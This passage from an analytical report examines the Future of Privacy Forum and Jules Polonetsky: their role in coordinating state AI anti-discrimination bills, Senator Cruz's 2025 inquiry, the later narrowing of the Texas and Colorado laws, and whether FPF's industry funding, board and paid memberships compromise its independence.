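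A press report excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* also names the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, as a critic of FPF. It describes the opposite complaint from consumer groups, that a company might escape the bills' requirements by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The bills waived those requirements where there was "sufficient human review". Ball noted that New York City's 2021 law on hiring software already had this weakness.

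In January 2025 the working group invited EPIC, which had filed the complaint against DoubleClick, to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills. EPIC (2025) asked for definitions without loopholes and a right for individuals to sue. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) later called Virginia's bill "extremely weak".

Both sides could be right about the same bill, since a careful company might spend heavily on assessments while a careless one avoided them with a token approval.

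### What Polonetsky said in February 2025

On January 24, 2025, Thierer asked Polonetsky on social media about FPF's part in the legislation, and Polonetsky called FPF a "neutral facilitator". In mid-February Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, claimed in a Fox News (2025) op-ed that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF and that nonprofits like it were "busy drafting state bills". Polonetsky replied to his critics on FPF's website on February 25.

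He wrote that lawmakers had run the group's agenda and discussions while FPF acted as a neutral facilitator. The group's published rules support his account, as does the invitation to EPIC, which wanted tougher bills than the group's members were writing. But FPF wrote in a 2024 report that its staff "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Staff can comment on a bill without endorsing it, so this does not contradict him outright.

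FPF was probably neutral between drafts, but it is harder to be neutral about whether states should legislate at all while helping 200 lawmakers coordinate. Polonetsky understood how state laws spread, saying in 2023 that once a few states have acted, "the path has been greased" for the next legislator (Marketing Brew's *Jules Polonetsky is ready for the ‘firehose’ of privacy rules to intensify*).

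He made a broader denial about Texas, writing that FPF "did not play any role" in the bill sponsored by Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, and had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, and had held hearings in the state. But Capriglione sat on the steering committee, and the working group, which FPF was still convening at the time, discussed his bill.

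The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025) traced the bill to the working group but gave no evidence of who wrote it. The bill had features that Colorado's law lacked, including a powerful state AI council and a list of banned uses, which suggests that Capriglione did more than copy a shared draft. Polonetsky's denial is believable if he meant that FPF did not write the bill, but it goes too far as a denial of "any role."

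He also denied that FPF had sought or received grants for its work with the group or on any other state legislation. He said the government grants mentioned in the op-ed paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on privacy-enhancing technologies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) describes its grant in similar terms and does not mention state laws. An outsider would need FPF's accounts to rule out any indirect subsidy through shared staff or overheads, but no critic has produced evidence of one.

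Polonetsky also wrote that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states" and that it agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. Ball's comparison is strong evidence that someone copied parts of the EU act into the Virginia bill, but it does not show that FPF did so.

Polonetsky's agreement with Vance was less of a change than it looked, since he had criticized the EU AI Act to Hendrix seven months earlier. But he objected then that the act overlapped with the GDPR, whereas Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Someone could object to the overlap and still want strict rules in a single law.

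The change of emphasis is clearer elsewhere in the statement. Polonetsky wrote that American companies should be "succeeding and winning against China", a theme missing from his 2024 argument. He did not mention discrimination, although the dispute was over bills against it and in 2024 he had regretted that Congress dropped civil rights language from its privacy bill. He did not retract anything he had said earlier or say whether the state bills were good.

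Polonetsky defended coordination, arguing that without a federal standard, the working group helped states find common ground and so avoid a "patchwork of conflicting and discordant AI laws" that would confuse consumers and burden companies. This fits his 2023 remark that responsible businesses "want and welcome clear lines".

The argument is strongest if the states would legislate anyway. A company would rather comply with twelve matching laws than twelve different ones, but it might well prefer two different laws and none in the other ten states. If meeting made lawmakers more likely to introduce bills, coordination could increase the total burden on companies even while making the laws more similar. A presentation to the New Mexico Legislature (2025) counted 18 similar bills that year and attributed them largely to legislators working together across state lines.

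Polonetsky withdrew FPF from the group so that "misperceptions" about it would not damage FPF's wider reputation. Four months earlier, FPF had announced the group's expansion with some excitement. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy later took over as convenor, according to the training company AI CERTs.

### Senator Cruz's letter

After FPF left the group, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on April 7. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he demanded lists of FPF's lobbyists and AI meetings, its communications about the AI Safety Institute, and every webpage it had changed since the 2024 election.

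Cruz's best-documented charge concerns a press release. In February 2024, FPF announced its grants from NSF and the Department of Energy as a way "to Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence", referring to President Biden's October 2023 order. Cruz cited an archived copy from December 2024 that still had this title. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. FPF then retitled the release *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. The current version no longer includes the passages about equity that Cruz quoted from the original.

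FPF's version also quotes an NSF official differently. In NSF's announcement, the official hopes that people will "benefit equitably" from shared data, but FPF's version lacks the word "equitably". The quotation FPF received may not have included it. If someone at FPF deleted it, that is more serious than changing a headline, because it alters an official's quoted words.

Cruz concluded that FPF was trying to hide its support for Biden's policy. FPF had a motive, since equity language had become a threat to its funding. But if it was trying to hide its past, it was careless. FPF's *Connecting Experts to Make Privacy-Enhancing Tech and AI Work for Everyone*, about a White House meeting under the same grant, still contained the word "equitably" in March 2026. FPF's page about the grant still referred to "marginalized and vulnerable groups" that June.

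There is much less evidence on Texas. In the letter, Cruz mentioned the Texas bill only in a footnote, as one of several "developed with FPF's assistance". His Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF "a key player" in creating the bill. Neither document gives a source for the claim. The press release also accused FPF of using federal grants to promote state laws, but in the letter Cruz only asked how far the grants had influenced that work.

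Cruz's claim about speech requires more inference than his others. FPF had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, whose parent agency, NIST, listed "offensive or hateful language" among the risks of generative AI. From this Cruz concluded that the real aim was to let the Biden administration build a framework for "policing speech". The documents he cites show that FPF was a member and that NIST was concerned about offensive output, but not that FPF asked anyone to restrict speech.

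Cruz wanted answers by April 21. Neither FPF nor the committee appears to have published a reply or any findings. The grant seems to still be in place. In June 2026, FPF's page still listed the grant's end date as June 2027 and Polonetsky as its principal investigator.

### The bills after FPF left

By then the critics were winning in the states. Virginia's legislature passed its bill on February 20, 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24 as too "burdensome", especially for smaller companies, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* (2025).

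Capriglione replaced his Texas bill ten days before that veto. The law firm Goodwin (2025) thought his first draft looked like a cross between Colorado's act and the EU AI Act. The new one dropped most of the duties on companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect in January 2026. It bans certain uses of AI and requires health care providers and government bodies to disclose when they use it, as Inside Privacy's *Texas Enacts AI Consumer Protection Law* explains. FPF staff members Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that lawmakers across the country were moving from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws about transparency.

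Colorado followed in May 2026. Its legislature had failed to agree on amendments the year before, and Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the act in court. Polis signed a replacement weeks before the original was due to take effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk programs and the impact assessments, and relies on existing discrimination law instead (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)).

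The employer with the ranking software must still tell applicants that it uses it. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain the software's role, let her correct wrong data and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* points out that these are mostly narrower versions of duties in the 2024 act, and that disclosure can help people bring discrimination claims. This partly addresses the weakness in Thierer's case, although an applicant who sees only her own rejection may not be able to show a pattern of bias.

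The replacement is close to Polonetsky's principle of using existing law first but fits less well with his other principle, building on privacy law. FPF's analysts observed that Rodriguez had borrowed heavily from Colorado's privacy statute, and that the governor's office moved away from the statute's terms in drafting the replacement.

In July, FPF asked the state to write rules that would reduce the resulting tension. It wanted the two laws to define automated decisions the same way and let companies meet both sets of disclosure duties together (Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026)). Polonetsky had made a similar complaint about the EU's two laws, though he does not seem to have commented on Colorado's himself.

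### Preemption and frontier AI laws

The other answer to a patchwork of state laws is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that criticized Colorado's by name. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025) explains that the order could not preempt those laws by itself. Even after Colorado narrowed its law, the FTC still objected to it in a proposed policy statement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

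Polonetsky does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium, the order, or California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate the developers of the largest AI models. FPF staff helped present both laws in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, but that does not imply support for either.

Polonetsky is concerned about a patchwork of state laws, but he has not said whether Congress should set a minimum that states can add to or forbid them to go further. He called coordination between states "particularly important in the absence of a federal standard", so he presumably thinks a federal standard would make it less necessary. A company that mainly wants uniform rules would prefer that Congress forbid states to go further, but people in states with stronger protections would then lose them.

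## Industry funding and whether Polonetsky speaks independently

Large technology companies have pressed Congress for years to override state privacy laws, and several of them have funded FPF. Critics have argued since FPF was founded that its positions serve its funders. This is hard to test, partly because Polonetsky had worked at internet companies for eight years before anyone funded FPF and may believe what he says.

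### Critics of the money

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was the first to attack FPF over AT&T's sponsorship, mocking it in a blog post the day after the Washington Post reported FPF's launch in November 2008. The ACLU wrote that phone companies had given customers' records to the government without warrants and now wanted to set privacy policy. The ACLU also found it telling that nobody had consulted it or the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. These were fair reasons for suspicion, but FPF had done almost no work yet to judge.

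The advertising industry attacked FPF within weeks for nearly the opposite reason. Christopher Wolf, Polonetsky's co-founder, wrote an op-ed in the Bangkok Post that criticized Google's data collection and advised it to follow companies such as AT&T, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. *AT&T Launches Google Privacy Attack* (Mark, 2008) pointed out that Wolf's law firm represented all three and that the op-ed mentioned neither this nor his role at FPF. Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, called FPF "a shill for their sole funder, AT&T". Polonetsky told MediaPost that Wolf's remarks did not reflect FPF's views.

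The undisclosed clients are the most concrete conflict of interest in these early complaints, though the conflict was Wolf's, not Polonetsky's. Zaneis had his own interest, since he spoke for the industry Wolf was criticizing. Zaneis's description also became outdated. An early list of supporters on the Kantara Initiative's *Future of Privacy Forum* page has 22 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo as well as AT&T. With that many supporters, no single company could easily dictate to FPF, but nearly all of them had an interest in collecting and using data.

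Bloomberg Law later counted $1.5 million that Google and Facebook gave to seven think tanks that work on privacy, including FPF, over the 18 months to the end of 2018. An equal share would have been about $143,000 a year, or 3% of the $4.8 million in revenue that FPF and a sister organization together reported for 2018. Even the whole sum, about $1 million a year, would have been about a fifth of their revenue. So these two companies probably mattered less to FPF than its corporate members did as a group.

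A 2019 Intercept article about industry-funded groups that wanted to override state privacy laws does not mention FPF or Polonetsky, so it is not evidence against either. It mainly criticized the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which had drafted a federal bill that would have overridden California's privacy law. Amazon, Verizon and Google were each giving CDT more than $200,000. Jeff Chester, whose privacy group opposed overriding state laws, said such donations were "basically lobbying dollars". CDT replied that it kept clear lines between funding and policy.

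The Intercept's method was sound because it compared the text of a bill with what the donors wanted. Doing the same with Polonetsky on preemption is difficult because he has not taken a clear position. CDT's later record also shows the limits of the method. In 2024, CDT's Samir Jain defended data minimization at FPF's conference, although strict minimization would restrict the kind of company that had funded CDT.

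### Polonetsky's defense and the board

Hendrix asked Polonetsky in July 2024 how he managed the tension between corporate funders and everyone else. He answered that explaining new laws accurately "pays the bills", while foundations support larger projects such as FPF's work with schools. He tells companies that FPF is not their trade group and that they should go elsewhere for one. He described FPF as closer to a think tank than to CDT or EPIC, which he said have a point of view.

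In defending his independence, Polonetsky relied most on the board of directors, his "actual bosses", who can hire and fire him. He said the board included no donors or corporations and that its members disagreed with one another. As examples, he named the academics Olivier Sylvain, formerly of the FTC, and Anita Allen on one side, and Alan Raul, a lawyer who represents companies, on the other. The board also had former chief privacy officers who, he said, were "not employed by anybody".

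The Future of Privacy Forum's *Board of Directors* page largely supports him. At least five of the 12 directors it lists are academics, and none appears to work for a large technology company. But "not employed by anybody" is too generous. Jane Horvath, formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, is a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn. Raul, the board's president, is a partner at Sidley Austin, where he founded the privacy and cybersecurity practice. Polonetsky told Hendrix that law firms are among FPF's paying members, but the board page does not show whether any director's firm is one of them.

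Several directors also came from companies and had first served on FPF's advisory board, a separate and much larger group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) lists Horvath, then at Apple, as a member of that group, along with Tom Moore of AT&T, Peter Lefkowitz of Citrix and Nuala O'Connor of Walmart. All four have since become directors. FPF announced Lefkowitz and O'Connor as directors together with Harriet Pearson, IBM's first chief privacy officer, and Anne Bradley, a former chief privacy officer at Nike.

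Bradley works for a company, Luminos.ai, but she joined it after Polonetsky's interview. O'Connor is harder to classify because she has run CDT and also worked for Amazon and DoubleClick. Former privacy officers no longer answer to their old employers, but they are likely to see a new rule as a compliance problem, much as Polonetsky does.

Companies have more say in the leadership council of FPF's Center for AI, which Polonetsky did not mention. Anne Flanagan told Hendrix that the council would "really steer the ship" on the subjects the center worked on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) names 30 founding members, of whom 18 came from companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Other members included state senator James Maroney and Guido Scorza of the Italian authority that had blocked ChatGPT. A think tank can favor its supporters by avoiding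 a subject, even if they don't choose its conclusions.

### What members pay for

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) publishes its membership prices. A company pays $35,000 a year for a seat on the advisory board, access to private meetings of privacy executives, and tracking of new legislation. For $50,000, FPF also briefs the company's staff. For $100,000 or more, FPF's staff are available for "periodic consultation on internal programs or product reviews", and its leaders give strategic guidance on public policy. Start-ups and non-profits can join for $15,000.

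This goes further than the analysis of new laws that Polonetsky described to Hendrix. If FPF privately advises a company on a product and then publicly comments on how governments should regulate such products, its tie to the company is closer than a newsletter's tie to a subscriber.

The advisory board seats are also awkward because the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) sells them while presenting the board as a safeguard against outside influence. *About FPF* (2022) states that FPF is not "the policy voice of any group of companies" and credits the advisory board and directors with keeping its work independent.

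The Future of Privacy Forum's *Advisory Board* page also lists members from outside industry, including Daniel Solove, who argues that AI is breaking privacy law, and staff of CDT and the advocacy group Public Knowledge. In 2021 the members included Adam Thierer, who later led the attack on FPF's work with state lawmakers. The current list has executives from Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and TikTok, but nobody from the ACLU, EFF or EPIC. FPF says all members serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions.

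It is hard to tell from FPF's tax filings who funds it. In its 2023 filing, the latest summarized in ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, FPF reported revenue of $9.1 million, about 92% of it from "contributions". The summary names no donors and does not separate companies from foundations or government grants. In February 2025, Polonetsky said that over 90% of FPF's funding is private, but he did not separate companies from foundations either.

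The 2024 annual report mentions more than 220 member organizations. If each paid $35,000, they would bring in about $7.7 million, most of the 2023 revenue. The true figure could be well above or below that, because some members pay less than the standard rate and others pay much more.

FPF also had small reserves. It spent $13.2 million in 2023, about $4 million more than it took in, and ended the year with net assets of $1.4 million, enough for five or six weeks at that rate. The sister organization held another $3.1 million but had nothing left by the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Privacy Forum*. Losing several large members at once would have hurt FPF, and Polonetsky would have had to replace them. His salary rose from about $703,000 in 2023 to $742,000 in 2024.

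Polonetsky can be right that FPF does not lobby, even though it tries to influence policy. US tax law generally defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so comments on agency rules do not count. A Senate Commerce Committee document notes that FPF has filed comments with federal agencies on subjects including AI in phone calls and transportation, and concludes that FPF has a point of view.

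### The student pledge and the hiring guide

Voluntary codes are a better test of independence than organization charts, because FPF has to ask companies for commitments and decide how to respond if one breaks them. FPF and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, introduced the Student Privacy Pledge in 2014. Signatories promised, among other things, not to sell students' personal information or use it to target ads at them. The pledge was voluntary, but the FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise.

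In December 2015, EFF complained to the FTC that Google had broken the pledge. Many schools gave students Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's software. EFF said the Chrome Sync feature, which was on by default, sent Google a record of students' browsing, and that Google used the data for its own purposes without parents' permission. Polonetsky said he did not think the complaint had merit.

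He may have been right. The pledge covered services for schools, and people could reasonably disagree about how far it applied to a general-purpose browser. But FPF had helped write the pledge and received money from Google, and it was now telling the public whether Google had complied. An outside panel with no financial stake would have been more convincing, whatever it decided. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint.

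FPF and the trade group later released a version of the pledge that the 2021 annual report calls "more stringent", and more than 220 companies had signed it by the end of that year. Polonetsky told Hendrix that almost 500 had signed the pledge in total. FPF has since retired the pledge. The federal laws that Polonetsky advises principals to start with still apply to school data, as do many state laws, but companies no longer have a common public promise that goes beyond them.

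FPF's guide to AI in hiring has an even closer connection to its members. FPF wrote it with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, whose software thousands of employers use, and updated it in February 2024. The guide makes recommendations for companies that develop hiring tools and employers that rely on them. All four companies have someone on FPF's current advisory board, and Workday's privacy chief also joined the AI council.

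Polonetsky told Hendrix that FPF negotiates such codes with companies and seeks input from academics and civil society so that the result is "well baked and well received". A negotiated code is therefore weak evidence of what he would want if he were writing alone. It also can't replace legislation such as the Colorado AI Act, because a company can abandon the code if following it becomes expensive. Still, an employer in a state without such a law might have had no other guidance.

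### What funding can and cannot prove

An argument's funding is a reason to check it but does not refute it. Polonetsky's complaint that the EU's AI and privacy laws overlap is right if two regulators give companies conflicting orders, whoever pays his salary. Funding matters more when outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning, as when his method of weighing benefits against risks requires someone to decide how much a benefit is worth. His silences are also hard to interpret. Saying nothing about preemption avoids offending any member, but he may simply be undecided.

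Funding can also be used to explain opposite actions by FPF, so finding such an explanation doesn't show that money caused them. The ACLU expected FPF to protect companies from regulation, while Zaneis accused it of attacking them. FPF looked independent when it convened lawmakers whose AI bills other industry groups opposed. But Thierer thought those bills would burden small firms most, so FPF's larger members might have been content with them.

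It seems more likely that companies support Polonetsky because he already agrees with much of what they want. He came close to saying so when he told Hendrix that FPF's people are "optimistic about tech and data" and that this is why many who disagree with some of its work still support it. In the same answer, he said that without clear laws and strong rules, technology would cause all the problems critics fear. If so, no funder has to tell him what to think. But a privacy expert who wanted companies to collect far less data would probably have found it much harder to raise $9 million a year from similar sources.

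Open opposition to a major funder would be good evidence of independence, but Polonetsky's record offers only partial examples. He distanced FPF from Wolf's op-ed when AT&T was reportedly its only funder, which took some courage, though he did not say that Wolf was wrong. In 2023 he insisted that OpenAI had to fit within existing law, but few companies would openly claim to be above the law, and an OpenAI lawyer was on FPF's AI council the following year.

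He has also made general demands that some members may dislike, such as restoring civil rights protections to the federal privacy bill. He criticized Congress and the EU by name when speaking to Hendrix, but companies only in general terms. When EFF complained about a specific practice of a named supporter, he sided with the supporter.
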